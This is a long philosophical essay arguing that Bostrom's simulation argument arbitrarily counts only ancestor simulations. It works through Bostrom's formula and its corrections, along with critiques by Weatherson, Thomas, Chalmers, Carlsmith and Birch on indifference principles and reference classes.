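# Why only ancestor simulations? An objection to Bostrom's simulation argument

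## The simulation argument and the objection to it

The simulation argument is a philosophical argument about whether we live inside a computer simulation. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford University, published it in the *Philosophical Quarterly* under the title *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). Bostrom argues that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level of technology survive to become "posthuman", Bostrom's word for having most of the technology that physical law allows.
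2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running simulations of their ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, in which case we almost certainly do too.

The argument does not settle which of them is true. People often confuse it with the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a simulation. That claim is only the last item on the list, so a person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. Replying to a critic in 2009, Bostrom wrote, "I believe that we are probably not simulated." In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declines to put a number on it.

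Many people who encounter Bostrom's simulation argument ask why it mentions ancestors at all. A civilisation with enough computing power to simulate its ancestors could simulate anything it liked, and we seem badly placed to guess what it would choose.

### From computing power to a fraction

Bostrom starts by assuming substrate-independence, the view in the philosophy of mind that conscious experience does not require a biological brain and that a computer running a suitable program would have it too. He assumes only that a close enough copy of the brain's computations, perhaps down to individual synapses, would be conscious, not that any program that behaves like a person would be. Anyone who rejects even this need not consider the rest of the argument, because simulated people would then not be conscious, so we could not be among them.

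Bostrom next estimates how much computation an ancestor simulation would need. He assumes that a human brain performs 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. He multiplies this by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and arrives at 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the whole mental history of humankind. (The product is about fifteen times larger, 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, but the error doesn't affect what follows.) Simulating the surroundings adds little computation, because simulators need to supply only what the inhabitants notice. They can leave out the inside of the Earth, and fill in the microscopic world when somebody looks through a microscope.

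Bostrom compares this with a computer the mass of a large planet, which could perform about 10^42 operations per second using designs we already understand. By his figures, it could simulate all of human mental history in one second with less than a millionth of its power. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2020) expresses the same estimate as a million human histories per second. With the multiplication corrected and the highest estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, the computer could still run more than 60,000 histories per second.

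So posthuman civilisations could run a great many simulations. What fraction of people would then live in them? Bostrom needs six quantities:

- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- f_P is the fraction of human-level technological civilisations that reach the posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, or that contain individuals with the interest and the means.
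- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that those interested civilisations run.
- N is the average number for posthuman civilisations as a whole, so N = f_I N_I.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

The 2003 paper gives the formula with little explanation. David Chalmers, a philosopher who defends his own version of the argument in the book *Reality+*, reconstructs the reasoning in the book's *Online Appendices for Reality+*. An average civilisation contributes H people who live outside any simulation. It has a chance f_P of becoming posthuman, and if it does, it runs N simulations on average. Each of these replays the whole history up to the posthuman stage, and so contains H people again. The average civilisation therefore contributes f_P N H simulated people, and their share of the total is

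f_sim = f_P N H / (f_P N H + H).

H cancels. Putting f_I N_I in place of N gives

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1).

The product f_P f_I N_I is the number of simulated people for every unsimulated one. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.01), that one in a thousand of those is interested in simulating its ancestors (f_I = 0.001), and that each interested civilisation runs a million simulations (N_I = 1,000,000). The product is then 10, so the fraction of people who are simulated, f_sim, is 10/11, or about 91%, even though only one civilisation in 100,000 runs any simulations.

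For f_sim to stay at a half or below, the product must be no greater than 1, so f_P times f_I must be no greater than 1/N_I. If N_I is a trillion, then f_P times f_I must be a trillionth or less, and at least one of the two fractions must be a millionth or less. A trillion is not extravagant, since one planet-sized machine running a million histories a second would reach it in under twelve days. As N_I grows, then, either hardly any civilisations become posthuman, or hardly any posthuman ones are interested, or nearly everyone lives in a simulation. "Hardly any" here means far less than the 1% and 0.1% of the worked case.

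This derivation contained a mistake that went unnoticed for years. H cancels only if the civilisations that go on to run simulations have about as many people beforehand as those that never do. Suppose there are only two civilisations. One becomes posthuman and runs a thousand simulations of its past, while the other has a thousand times as many people and dies out. The formula gives 99.8% for the simulated fraction, but the true figure is about half. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) reported the problem and offered two repairs. The first assumes that the difference in population is not astronomically large. If simulating civilisations typically have 100 billion people before the posthuman stage, and the assumption allows for a millionfold difference, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion people to violate it, which is 20 billion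 at a time for about 100 million years. The second repair compares only people at our own point in history, such as those born a given length of time from the first one-megahertz processor, so that a civilisation doesn't count for more because it lasts longer. Either repair seems to me enough to save the three-way conclusion.

All this yields a fraction, and a fraction is not yet anyone's degree of belief, or credence. Bostrom gets from one to the other with what he calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information bearing on whether you are one of them, your credence that you live in a simulation should be x:

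Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x.

Bostrom compares living in a simulation to carrying a certain sequence in your "junk" DNA. Suppose that x% of people carry the sequence, and that it has no effects and no known correlation with anything observable. Unless you have had a gene test, your credence that you carry it should be x%. Carriers lead different lives from everyone else, and from each other, but these differences don't help you tell whether you are a carrier if none of them has any known link with the sequence. Bostrom also points out that if nearly everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets that they do, nearly everyone wins.

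### Where ancestor simulations come in

Bostrom introduces the term "ancestor simulation" in passing, while estimating the computing power one would need. It means a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind, in enough detail for the people in it to be conscious. In his formula, N_I is a number of ancestor simulations and f_I is the fraction of civilisations interested in running them, which is why the second of his three propositions is about ancestor simulations.

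The restriction to ancestor simulations does not appear in the definition of f_sim, which covers people in simulations of any kind, or in the indifference principle or the simulation hypothesis. Yet the calculation counts only people in ancestor simulations, and its result is presented as the share of people who live in simulations of any kind. This is correct only if every simulated person with human-type experiences lives in an ancestor simulation, which Chalmers lists among the assumptions in the formula that he finds questionable.

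The definition is slightly inconsistent. It mentions humankind, but the formula averages over all human-level civilisations, and another species' ancestor simulations would presumably simulate that species, not humans. The 2003 paper uses broader language elsewhere. Its abstract describes posthumans simulating their evolutionary history "(or variations thereof)", and its introduction describes them simulating their forebears "or people like their forebears". Bostrom and Kulczycki keep the variations in their definition, and add that we might live in a simulation that is not an ancestor simulation. A history in which the industrial revolution began in China would surely count as a variation. A game set on invented continents, whose characters think and feel as we do, probably would not, though it is hard to say exactly what counts.

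### The objection

The objection has two parts, and they are worth keeping apart because an answer to one need not be an answer to the other.

The first part of the objection is that the restriction to ancestors is arbitrary, because simulators could create people like us for many purposes. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), Chalmers expects them to run simulations for the same reasons people do now, including science, engineering and prediction, and suggests that they might simulate many universes with different laws to learn what universes are possible. None of these purposes requires simulating ancestors, and neither does entertainment. In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), Weatherson introduces Bostrom's argument using *The Sims*, a computer game in which players look after a neighbourhood of simulated people. Weatherson supposes that the characters will one day be conscious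 and will come to outnumber humans, unless humanity dies out, runs short of computing power or loses interest in such games. This version of Bostrom's argument doesn't involve ancestors.

If that is right, we could be living in a simulation even if the second proposition is true. A civilisation could be wholly indifferent to its ancestors and still simulate many people like us for the sake of a game. Bostrom's three-way conclusion would survive, since it requires only that at least one proposition be true.

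People raise this objection more often in discussion than in papers devoted to it. On internet forums, some readers ask why the simulated civilisation must ever have been real. In his FAQ, Bostrom answers a questioner who finds the argument "too anthropocentric" and asks about simulators of an alien species. He replies that other kinds of simulation are possible but that the method is more solid for ancestors. Chalmers mentions the point briefly in a list of six quibbles with the formula. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), which sorts simulations into kinds, proposes a patch to the argument and describes the original as assuming that human civilisation is the only one. That description fits Bostrom's definition of an ancestor simulation, but not his formula, which averages over many civilisations.

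Most of the published criticism concerns other parts of the argument. Weatherson criticises the indifference principle. Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, objects that Bostrom has to be sceptical about some of our evidence while trusting the rest. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, keeps the restriction to ancestors, but explains that it is meant to pick out simulations about as large and complex as our universe, which need not repeat the details of history. But then a simulation of an invented world should do equally well if it is that large and complex.

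The second part of the objection concerns motives. We can use physics to estimate roughly how much computing power a posthuman civilisation could have, but we have no comparable way to estimate what it would want, so f_I is a guess. N_I also involves a guess. Bostrom infers that N_I is enormous from the computing power available, but this shows only how many simulations an interested civilisation *could* run. It might run five, for its historians, and stop. The 2011 paper deals with such cases by wording the second proposition in terms of interest in running "a significant number" of ancestor simulations, so a civilisation that stops at five counts as uninterested. This protects the three-way conclusion but makes the argument depend even more on what simulators want.

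The strongest statement of this worry by a philosopher is in Godfrey-Smith (2023), *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, a talk given at a symposium on Chalmers's book. Godfrey-Smith asks why anyone would bother to run such simulations in large numbers, and why, if the purpose is research, they would simulate a whole world when a small region for a short time might do. If we don't know, Godfrey-Smith thinks, the argument has a bigger problem than a somewhat lower probability. It was supposed to start from our own picture of the world, including what intelligent agents are likely to do, and show that this picture gives us grounds for doubting our situation. If we can only say "who knows why they'd do it?" at the crucial step, our picture hasn't given us those grounds.

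Chalmers answers that the conclusion is a disjunction of three propositions and already allows for uncertainty about motives, since one of the three is that those able to run simulations choose not to. He is right, so ignorance of motives cannot refute the argument. But it can still be a problem for anyone who assigns probabilities to the propositions. Bostrom ends his 2003 paper by suggesting that we divide our credence roughly evenly among them, and it is hard to defend that division, or any other, without some view of what posthumans are likely to want.

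Scientists have raised the same doubt less formally. Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* reports a debate at the American Museum of Natural History in April 2016, at which the physicist Lisa Randall rated the chances of the hypothesis "effectively zero". Randall observed that "we mostly are interested in ourselves", then said, "I don't know why this higher species would want to simulate us." This objection has some force against alien simulators, but it is weaker against Bostrom's own case, because posthumans who were mostly interested in themselves might well be curious about where they came from.

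## Why Bostrom counts only ancestor simulations

Bostrom explains the restriction in a parenthesis in his FAQ answer about alien simulators. His main reply there is that the simulation hypothesis already includes them, because if we live inside a computer, whichever civilisation built it is our "home" civilisation by definition.

That answer settles a question about words. Under the definition, no simulators can be alien to us, but they may still be nothing like us, and our history may be unrelated to theirs. Bostrom readily accepts this. He writes that simulators might create many people who differ greatly from the simulators' own ancestors, or whose world differs greatly from the simulators' own, and that we may be living in such a simulation.

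Bostrom counts only ancestor simulations because he has two difficulties with counting other kinds, not because he thinks the others are impossible or even rare. He sees no way to estimate the probability that our simulators resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about their motives. He also doubts that a principle of indifference extends to a reference class of very different "observer-moments". An observer-moment is a brief stretch of one observer's experience, and a reference class is the group among whom you ask which one you might be. For these reasons, he calls the method "more solid" for ancestor simulations.

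Whether it is more solid depends on what we can know about how many people are in the simulations and whether we could be any of them.

### Counting the people

An ancestor simulation has the same population as the past it replays, which is why H cancels in Bostrom's formula. Anyone who knows the number of simulations can therefore calculate the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people without estimating how big a simulation would be. A game or invented world might contain a dozen conscious characters or a trillion, so a forecast that posthumans will run a million of them would leave the number of simulated people almost entirely unknown. Counting only simulations as large and complex as our universe, as Harris intends, would ease this difficulty.

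The conversion is not automatic. The mistake that Bostrom and Kulczycki reported in 2011 arose at this step, and their first repair assumes that civilisations which run no simulations are at most, say, a million times as populous as those that do. Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found another error while trying to write the repaired argument in formal logic. The proof in the 2011 appendix assumes that the populations differ by a factor of at most the number of simulations divided by a million, which is not the assumption stated in the text.

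With the assumption as stated, the argument requires far more simulations. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, and that one in a hundred of those runs simulations in large numbers. There are then 9,999 other civilisations for each one that runs them. Suppose also that the simulating civilisation has a population of one unit and each of the others has a million units. The unsimulated population is then 9,999,000,001 units. For 99% of all people to live in simulations, the simulated population must be 99 times as large. Each simulation adds one unit, so the simulating civilisation has to run about 990 billion simulations.

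Computing power is no obstacle, since a planet-sized machine running 60,000 histories a second would finish in a little over six months. The problem is that Bostrom's second proposition now concerns interest in running nearly a trillion simulations, so a civilisation that ran a billion and stopped would count as uninterested. Wehr complains that the phrase "a significant number" hides this. The figure depends heavily on the millionfold allowance. If the other civilisations are only ten times as populous, about ten million simulations are enough, but we have no observations of other civilisations to help us choose between ten and a million. So although counting only ancestor simulations fixes the size of each simulation, we still have to guess the size of the unsimulated population.

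Bostrom considers other kinds of simulation when he can compare their numbers. Near the end of the 2003 paper, he discusses simulations that include only a small group of people or a single person. Everyone else is a "shadow-person", whom the computer simulates just well enough that the fully simulated people don't notice. He calls a simulation of one mind a "me-simulation". An ancestor simulation contains about 100 billion people, so most simulated people would live in me-simulations only if there were more than about 100 billion me-simulations for every ancestor simulation. Bostrom concludes that you should not think you are in a me-simulation unless you think they are far more common than complete simulations.

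On Bostrom's own estimates, a ratio of 100 billion me-simulations to one ancestor simulation may not be prohibitive. Simulating brains takes up nearly all of a simulation's computing power, so one ancestor simulation needs roughly as much as 100 billion single minds. If shadow-people needed almost none, the same computing power would produce about as many conscious people in me-simulations as in ancestor simulations. If they needed nearly as much as conscious people, me-simulations would be extremely wasteful. Bostrom says it is unclear how much less they would need, and he is not sure that anything could behave just like a person without being conscious. His comparison therefore doesn't settle whether the ratio is prohibitive, but in making it he does consider a kind of simulation that his formula omits.

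Bostrom goes further in the FAQ when he answers whether someone like Elon Musk has more reason than the rest of us to believe the simulation hypothesis. He suggests that simulators may find world-historical figures more interesting than ordinary people. If they run partial simulations centred on such figures, the famous have a disproportionate share of human experience, and so an extra reason to think they are simulated. He calls the epistemology of this reasoning "murky". He was more dismissive twenty years earlier, when he called considerations about which lives are interesting "at best weak and speculative", as the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) quotes him in *Simulation Expectation*. These considerations are speculations about simulators' motives, and if Bostrom can entertain them for partial simulations of Elon Musk, it is hard to see why he should exclude them for invented worlds.

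### Whether we could be any of them

Even if we knew the numbers, Bostrom would still need his indifference principle to get from them to a credence. His 2003 paper distinguishes two cases. In the easier one, all the minds have exactly the same experiences as yours. In the other, they resemble yours only in being typical human minds, and each has its own experiences. Bostrom maintains that the principle holds in both cases, and he needs the second to count 100 billion different lives.

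Bostrom had earlier relied on a weaker assumption. In a mailing-list message of December 2001, *Re: The Simulation Argument*, he wrote that the simulation argument presupposes only that "subjectively indistinguishable" observer-moments belong in the same reference class. He was distinguishing it from the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity probably does not have a vast future ahead of it. The doomsday argument compares us with people whose experiences we know are not ours.

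This weaker assumption would be enough if ancestor simulations were, strictly, exact replays of the entire mental history of humankind. Everyone who ever lived would then have a counterpart in every replay with the same experiences, and nobody could tell from experience which of them they were. This would be a good reason to count only ancestor simulations, though Bostrom does not offer it. In practice, posthumans could hardly find out what every medieval farmer was thinking, so they would have to make reconstructions, and Bostrom needs the looser form of indifference for these because the people in them would resemble the dead without duplicating them.

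Weatherson attacked this step in the same journal in 2003. In *Are You a Sim?*, he concedes for the sake of argument that most people like us will be simulated, but denies that we should therefore think we probably are. The paper begins with simulated people who are future characters in *The Sims*, whom players make up as they please.

Weatherson takes Bostrom's principle to be an instance of a general one, which says that for any property Φ,

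Cr(Φ | f_Φ = x) = x.

That is, if you know that a fraction x of human-like agents have the property, your credence that you have it should be x. Weatherson tries four readings of this principle on an imaginary, perfectly rational person called Rat.

On the first reading, the principle covers Rat's present credences about every property. It is then plainly false, because Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be sure that she does.

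The second reading limits the principle to properties that Rat does not know whether she has. In Weatherson's counterexample, Rat stubbed her toe last night while rocking in her chair, drinking vodka, watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens and thinking about Bostrom's argument. A C is anyone who has had an experience almost exactly like this. Rat knows that she is a C, and is very confident that nobody else is. A "suman" is anyone who is either an unsimulated C or a simulated person who is not a C. Hardly anyone is a C, so the fraction of people who are sumans is almost the same as the fraction who are simulated. If the fraction who are simulated is above 0.9, the fraction who are sumans is above 0.85.

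Rat does not know whether she is simulated, so she does not know whether she is a suman either, and the principle applies to both questions. She should have a credence above 0.9 that she is simulated and above 0.85 that she is a suman, so her credence that she is both must be above 0.75. No C is both, so her credence that she is a C must be below 0.25. But she knows that she is a C, because she remembers the toe.

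An obvious response is to exclude properties like being a suman. Rat knows that if she is a suman, she is a particular kind of suman, an unsimulated C. On the third reading, therefore, the principle does not apply when a person knows something of this sort. But Rat also knows that if she is simulated, she is a simulated C, so the principle no longer applies to being simulated, and Bostrom's conclusion does not follow. Weatherson thinks that any purely formal rule will fail in this way. He compares the problem to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an artificial colour word that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. One can define "simulated" in terms of "suman" as easily as the other way round, so one cannot tell from the form of the definitions which property is legitimate.

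The last reading concerns the credences Rat would have before she had any evidence. Weatherson finds the principle reasonable there, but it constrains her present credences only if all her evidence is probabilistically independent of whether she is simulated. We have no reason to think that being a C is likelier for unsimulated people than for simulated ones, but that doesn't give us a reason to think it is equally likely. Weatherson suspects that people infer the second from the first. The same inference would also lead to the conclusion that Rat's evidence is independent of whether she is a suman, and the two results contradict each other. Weatherson concludes that Rat may rationally remain very confident that she is human, even if she knows that most people like her are not.

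Bostrom replied in the same journal with *The simulation argument* (2005), which discusses the grue-like predicates and the theory of evidence behind some of Weatherson's doubts. On his website, *The Simulation Argument*, he says that Weatherson misinterpreted the indifference principle, gave no sound argument against the correct interpretation, and did not address the original paper's arguments for it. One of those arguments is that if everybody lived in a simulation, you could deduce that you did too. As the simulated share rises through 98%, 99% and 99.9%, your credence that you are simulated should plausibly rise gradually towards certainty.

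The complaint about misinterpretation has some merit. Bostrom proposed indifference about having a property only when nothing you know is relevant to whether you have it, not whenever you are unsure. Rat's memory of last night is highly relevant to whether she is a suman, since for a C, being a suman just means being unsimulated. Whether her memory is also relevant to her being simulated depends on how common Cs are inside and outside simulations, and that depends on which simulations one has in mind.

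Suppose that there is one unsimulated history, containing one C, and that posthumans run nine faithful replays of it. There are then ten Cs, of whom nine are simulated and only the original is a suman. Rat was wrong to think she was the only C, but in a world of faithful replays she could not have been entitled to think so. A person who knows that she is one of the ten should have a credence of 0.9 that she is simulated and 0.1 that she is a suman. These credences differ because more of the ten are simulated than are sumans, so no rule about definitions is needed. Weatherson asked for a reason to think that Rat's evidence is independent of whether she is simulated. A faithful replay provides one, because it contains each kind of experience in the same proportion as the original history.

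*The Sims* provides no such reason. If the characters in a future game seldom drink vodka in rocking chairs, then a C is more likely to be unsimulated than the overall fraction implies, and we cannot say by how much. By starting from the game, Weatherson left out the feature of Bostrom's argument that best answers the objection. This seems to be the best case for counting only ancestor simulations, and it is a better one than Bostrom spells out in his parenthesis.

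Bostrom's reply has limits, though. Weatherson restated the objection in a blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004), in a form that no longer depends on invented properties. Weatherson argues that I should be indifferent, at most, among beings whose experiences I cannot tell from my own, and that there are probably no such beings besides me, so there is no reason to include beings I know I am not in the reference class. Exact replays would contain many beings whose experiences I could not tell from mine, but reconstructions would not. For reconstructions, Bostrom has to rely on his comparison with junk DNA, which is persuasive as long as the reconstructions are good.

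Weatherson also argues that evidence may consist of more than experience. Neither this point nor the replies to it depend on whether the simulations are of ancestors. Someone who sees a dagger may have evidence that a simulated person looking at a simulated dagger lacks, even if the simulated person could never discover this. In the blog post's analogy, after four martinis you may be unable to tell your condition from the one you were in after two, but it doesn't follow that you couldn't tell the difference after two. Likewise, if we are not simulated, we may have evidence that shows it. According to an earlier version of Thomas's paper, *Simulation expectation* (2021), Bostrom replied that where most people are simulated, "illusions are ubiquitous", and that anyone who knows this cannot trust appearances. The same paper attributes a second reply to both Bostrom and Chalmers, which is that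 people in a rich enough simulation do have real eyes and see real things.

### The choice of a reference class

Thomas holds that a person may, within limits, choose the reference class to suit the argument. In Thomas's example, one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer, so a smoker with no other relevant information should have a credence of 1/15 in developing it. This reasoning requires the smoker to know the frequency of cancer among smokers and little else that is relevant. In the case of simulations, both conditions are hard to satisfy at once.

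If you define the class by everything you know about yourself, you have no further evidence that could change the calculation. But few simulated people, and perhaps none, will fit so detailed a description, however many simulated worlds there are. If you instead define the class broadly enough to include most people who have ever lived, it may have a great many simulated members. But the definition then leaves out much of what you know about yourself, and some of that may bear on whether you are simulated. Thomas finds this tension both in the argument people usually draw from Bostrom and in Thomas's own version, which uses an expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people.

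The 2021 version uses an example from astronomy. We ordinarily think we know that the universe is more than ten billion years old and that vast expanses of it were lifeless for much of that time. Few simulated worlds would really be like that, since it would be easier to simulate a small inhabited region and make the rest look right. If the reference class includes only people whose universe really is vast and mostly lifeless, few simulated people belong to it. If it also includes people in other kinds of universe, the age and emptiness of our universe are additional evidence that we are not simulated.

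One response is to include everyone whose universe *appears* vast and mostly lifeless. This requires our evidence to consist of how things appear, which Weatherson disputes. Thomas would prefer to avoid this requirement, and suggests that even if evidence is knowledge, the appearances may make it so likely that we are simulated that we cannot know our universe is as it seems. Thomas admits to having no compelling argument for this. If we expect the class to include an extremely large number of simulated members, the remaining evidence would have to be very strong to outweigh them.

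Thomas provisionally settles on the class of people living on "minor variants of 21st century Earth". This class leaves out some people in ancestor simulations and includes some people who are not in one. A faithful replay of human life that ended in the ninth century would add nobody to it, and neither would a replay of another species' past on a planet unlike ours. A copy of present-day Earth made by beings unrelated to us would add eight billion people, although none of them would be an ancestor of anyone outside the simulation. We cannot easily rule out being one of these eight billion. Bostrom's method is comparatively solid because the simulated people have experiences like ours, in roughly the same proportions as unsimulated people do. Ancestry is one reason to expect this resemblance, but only if the simulating civilisation's ancestors were like us.

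## What happens when other simulations are counted

If the method is solid because simulated people resemble us, the argument can keep the resemblance and drop the ancestors. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, sets out the version that he defends in his 2022 book:

1. If there are no sim blockers, most humanlike beings are simulated.
2. If most humanlike beings are simulated, we probably are too.
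3. So if there are no sim blockers, we are probably simulated.

A humanlike being has roughly the same sorts of conscious experience as we do. A sim blocker is anything that prevents simulated worlds from containing many more humanlike beings than unsimulated ones. Chalmers lists Bostrom's first two propositions as sim blockers, along with the possibilities that simulated beings cannot be intelligent or conscious, that simulators avoid creating conscious beings, and that simulations take too much computing power. Bostrom covers consciousness and computing power in his assumptions instead. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers calls this division between assumptions and propositions fairly arbitrary, since an assumption like substrate-independence is far from obvious.

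In this version, a simulation's purpose does not matter. A game counts as much as a reconstruction of the past if the people in it are humanlike. Chalmers adds that simulators need not copy anyone who ever existed.

### Adding other simulations to the formula

It is easy to widen Bostrom's formula in the same way. Let M be the average number of other simulated populations like ours per posthuman civilisation, measured in whole human histories. The simulated fraction becomes

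f_sim = f_P (f_I N_I + M) / (f_P (f_I N_I + M) + 1).

Some invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.01), one posthuman civilisation in a billion is interested in simulating its ancestors (f_I = 10^-9), and each interested civilisation runs a million ancestor simulations (N_I = 10^6). If these are the only simulations, f_sim is about 0.001%. Now suppose the average posthuman civilisation also produces 1,000 histories' worth of people like us in games, experiments and invented worlds (M = 1,000). There are then ten simulated people for every unsimulated one, and f_sim is about 91%.

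M cannot be negative, so counting more simulations of people like us can only raise f_sim. In the example, f_sim stays at a half or below only if the average posthuman civilisation produces no more than 100 histories' worth of simulated people like us, across all purposes. The second proposition must therefore be broadened to the claim that almost no posthuman civilisations make such people in large numbers for any reason. This is a stronger claim than that they are indifferent to simulating their ancestors, so anyone who relied on that indifference to avoid the simulation hypothesis needs a further reason.

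M is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on the number of simulated people rather than the number of simulations. Chalmers argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that even a great many one-person simulations may contain few people. Bostrom made the same point about me-simulations. On Bostrom's figure of 100 billion people in a history, a million one-person games would add only 0.00001 to M. For M to reach 1,000, posthuman civilisations would have to average 100 trillion simulated lives each.

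Those lives must also be like ours. Chalmers requires humanlike beings to share our main "sim signs" and "nonsim signs", features of experience that make it more or less likely that a person is simulated. A character whose makers regularly appear in the sky would not qualify. If only one simulated person in 10,000 qualifies, 1,000 histories' worth of simulated people add 0.1 to M, and f_sim in the example falls from 91% to about 0.1%. We can only guess the proportion for games and invented worlds, unlike for faithful replays.

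A wider count may also have to include more people outside simulations. Chalmers points out that posthumans might re-create human history with living people on planets engineered to support life, or build robots with experiences like ours. If they also made 1,000 histories' worth of these people and robots, f_sim in the example would drop from 91% to about 48%. Another possible sim blocker is therefore that civilisations will create more unsimulated humanlike beings than simulated ones. Chalmers thinks physical resource considerations give us reason to doubt that they will, but he regards the question as substantive.

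### Counting other kinds of observer

Enlarging the reference class is different from counting more simulations of people like us. Suppose one unsimulated human population creates 1,000 simulated populations of squid-people, each as large as its own, with tentacles instead of hands. Then f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%, among all observers, but zero among humans. Someone who sees that they have hands knows they are not one of the squid-people, so the 99.9% seems irrelevant to whether they are simulated.

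The physicist Sean Carroll uses the larger class to object to the simulation argument. He argues that, on the argument's usual assumptions, most observers live in worlds too impoverished to support many simulations. We should therefore expect to live in such a world, but we appear not to. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers replies that his own premises concern only beings with experiences like ours, most of whom live in rich worlds. He compares Carroll's reasoning to an argument that ants cannot be conscious because, if they were, nearly all conscious beings would be ants or something simpler, and we should have expected to be one of them.

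The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2022 that we cannot dismiss the squid case so easily, because the arguments from squid simulations and ancestor simulations either both succeed or both fail. In Carlsmith's version, humans are the only intelligent species in a finite universe, and a world government decrees that all simulations must be of squid-people. Some of the squid-people live through what looks to them like the early history of a civilisation that will one day run its own simulations.

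Carlsmith distinguishes two types of argument for thinking that we are simulated. In one type, we start with our ordinary picture of the world, add the simulations that our descendants will run, and ask where in that picture we are. This reasoning can work. Suppose you wake in a white room and read that there are nine simulated people and one unsimulated person in rooms like yours, each with a random number written on their hand. Your number doesn't help you tell whether you are simulated, so you should be about 90% confident that you are. But if the nine simulated beings are squids, you can see that you are not one of them.

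By the same reasoning, Carlsmith could rule out being in an ancestor simulation by looking at his bookshelf. Our descendants will not know exactly which books he owned, so nobody in their simulations, however careful, will see his exact row of books. Among the people the argument considers, only an unsimulated person sees it. Carlsmith finds this a poor reason for confidence, and he illustrates why with a scientist whose scanner copies her experiences into nine simulated people. The copies are perfect except for the random specks of light in her visual field. It would be silly for her to feel sure she is not simulated because she sees the specks, and then to start doubting it when she learns that a student had fixed the scanner to copy the specks too.

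The other type of argument compares whole worlds that have a similar structure. Suppose a world contains one original twenty-first century and nine good simulations of it. Before you have observed anything, you have no reason to think a particular row of books is more likely to turn up in the original than in any one of the simulations, so each of the ten should get the same probability. When you later see the books, you cannot give more than 10% probability to being in the original.

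Carlsmith then applies this method to the squids. He describes the world more abstractly, as one in which one species simulates another, which wrongly expects to simulate a third. Humans who plan to simulate squids could be the first species or the second. Suppose you think it ten times more likely beforehand that humans are the first, and that there are 1,000 simulated populations. If humans are the simulated species, 1,000 populations have observations like yours, compared with only one if they are not. The odds that you are simulated are still 1,000 to 10, or 100 to 1. Chalmers makes a similar point about buttons. If you press a red button that creates a trillion people who each experience pressing a green one, you are not one of those people, but you might be one of a trillion red-button pressers whom somebody created by pressing a green button.

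The squid case and the ancestor case are less alike than Carlsmith suggests. In the ancestor case, all the worlds compared contain ten human populations, so it makes no difference whether we count humans or all observers. In the squid case, the worlds contain different numbers of humans, and the factor of 1,000 depends on treating each human population as a separate chance for your observations to occur. If we instead ask what share of humans would have those observations, the answer is the same whether humans are simulated or not, and the odds remain at the initial ten to one against being simulated. Someone can therefore accept the argument for ancestors and reject it for squids, but must then defend humans as the right reference class.

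Carlsmith also has doubts about the method, first because similarity is vague. If the squid-people all had a label in their visual field identifying them as simulated, there would be no closely matching world in which we were the simulated species, since we see no labels. We could make the two worlds similar again by describing both as places where some beings simulate others who have various beliefs, but a description that loose hardly requires us to treat them as equally likely.

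Quantities cause a further problem, because a probability can depend on which quantity you treat as evenly distributed. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if you treat all lengths as equally likely, but 1/8 if you treat all volumes as equally likely. Carlsmith expects a similar problem if our descendants simulate only people who are much happier than we are, because we would need a view of how happy people tend to be across all possible worlds.

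Carlsmith also worries that large numbers of simulations could outweigh any evidence. In one example, simulations seem to require far too much computing power to be feasible, everyone opposes running them, and an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth. There might still be a richer world in which somebody runs a trillion simulations of people in exactly this predicament. Even if you initially thought that world a billion times less probable, the odds would be 1,000 to 1 in favor of your being in one of its simulations. Evidence about computing power would then hardly matter, although Bostrom's argument was supposed to rest on it. Carlsmith accepts that one can block the inference by giving very populous worlds a very low prior probability, or by comparing only worlds with the same number of observers, but remains wary.

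### What we can know about the simulators' computers

Counting invented worlds raises a more serious problem. We expect N_I and M to be large because posthumans would have enormous computing power, and our evidence for this comes from the physics we observe. Simulators re-creating their own past would have a reason to copy their own physics, but the designers of an invented world might not. The less our simulators resemble us, the less we can learn about their computers by studying our own world.

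Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, presses a related objection against Bostrom's original argument. Birch identifies three claims that cannot all be true:

- We have good scientific evidence about the physical limits of computation.
- We have no evidence that bears on whether we are simulated, such as evidence that we have real, physical hands.
- Our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computation.

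Bostrom needs the evidence about computation to show that posthumans could run many simulations. But he also needs us to lack evidence about our bodies, because his indifference principle applies only to people who have no other evidence. His argument therefore requires a strangely selective scepticism, on which we know more about the limits of computation than about our own hands.

Chalmers says that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains ours, since a real machine must be at least as powerful as any machine it simulates. Birch answers that simulators could create the mere appearance of powerful computers by simulating one observer's experiences, without simulating the computers at all. The computers we observe therefore may not set even a minimum for the power of real ones. A simulated person can safely infer only that at least one civilisation was able to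 run at least one simulation.

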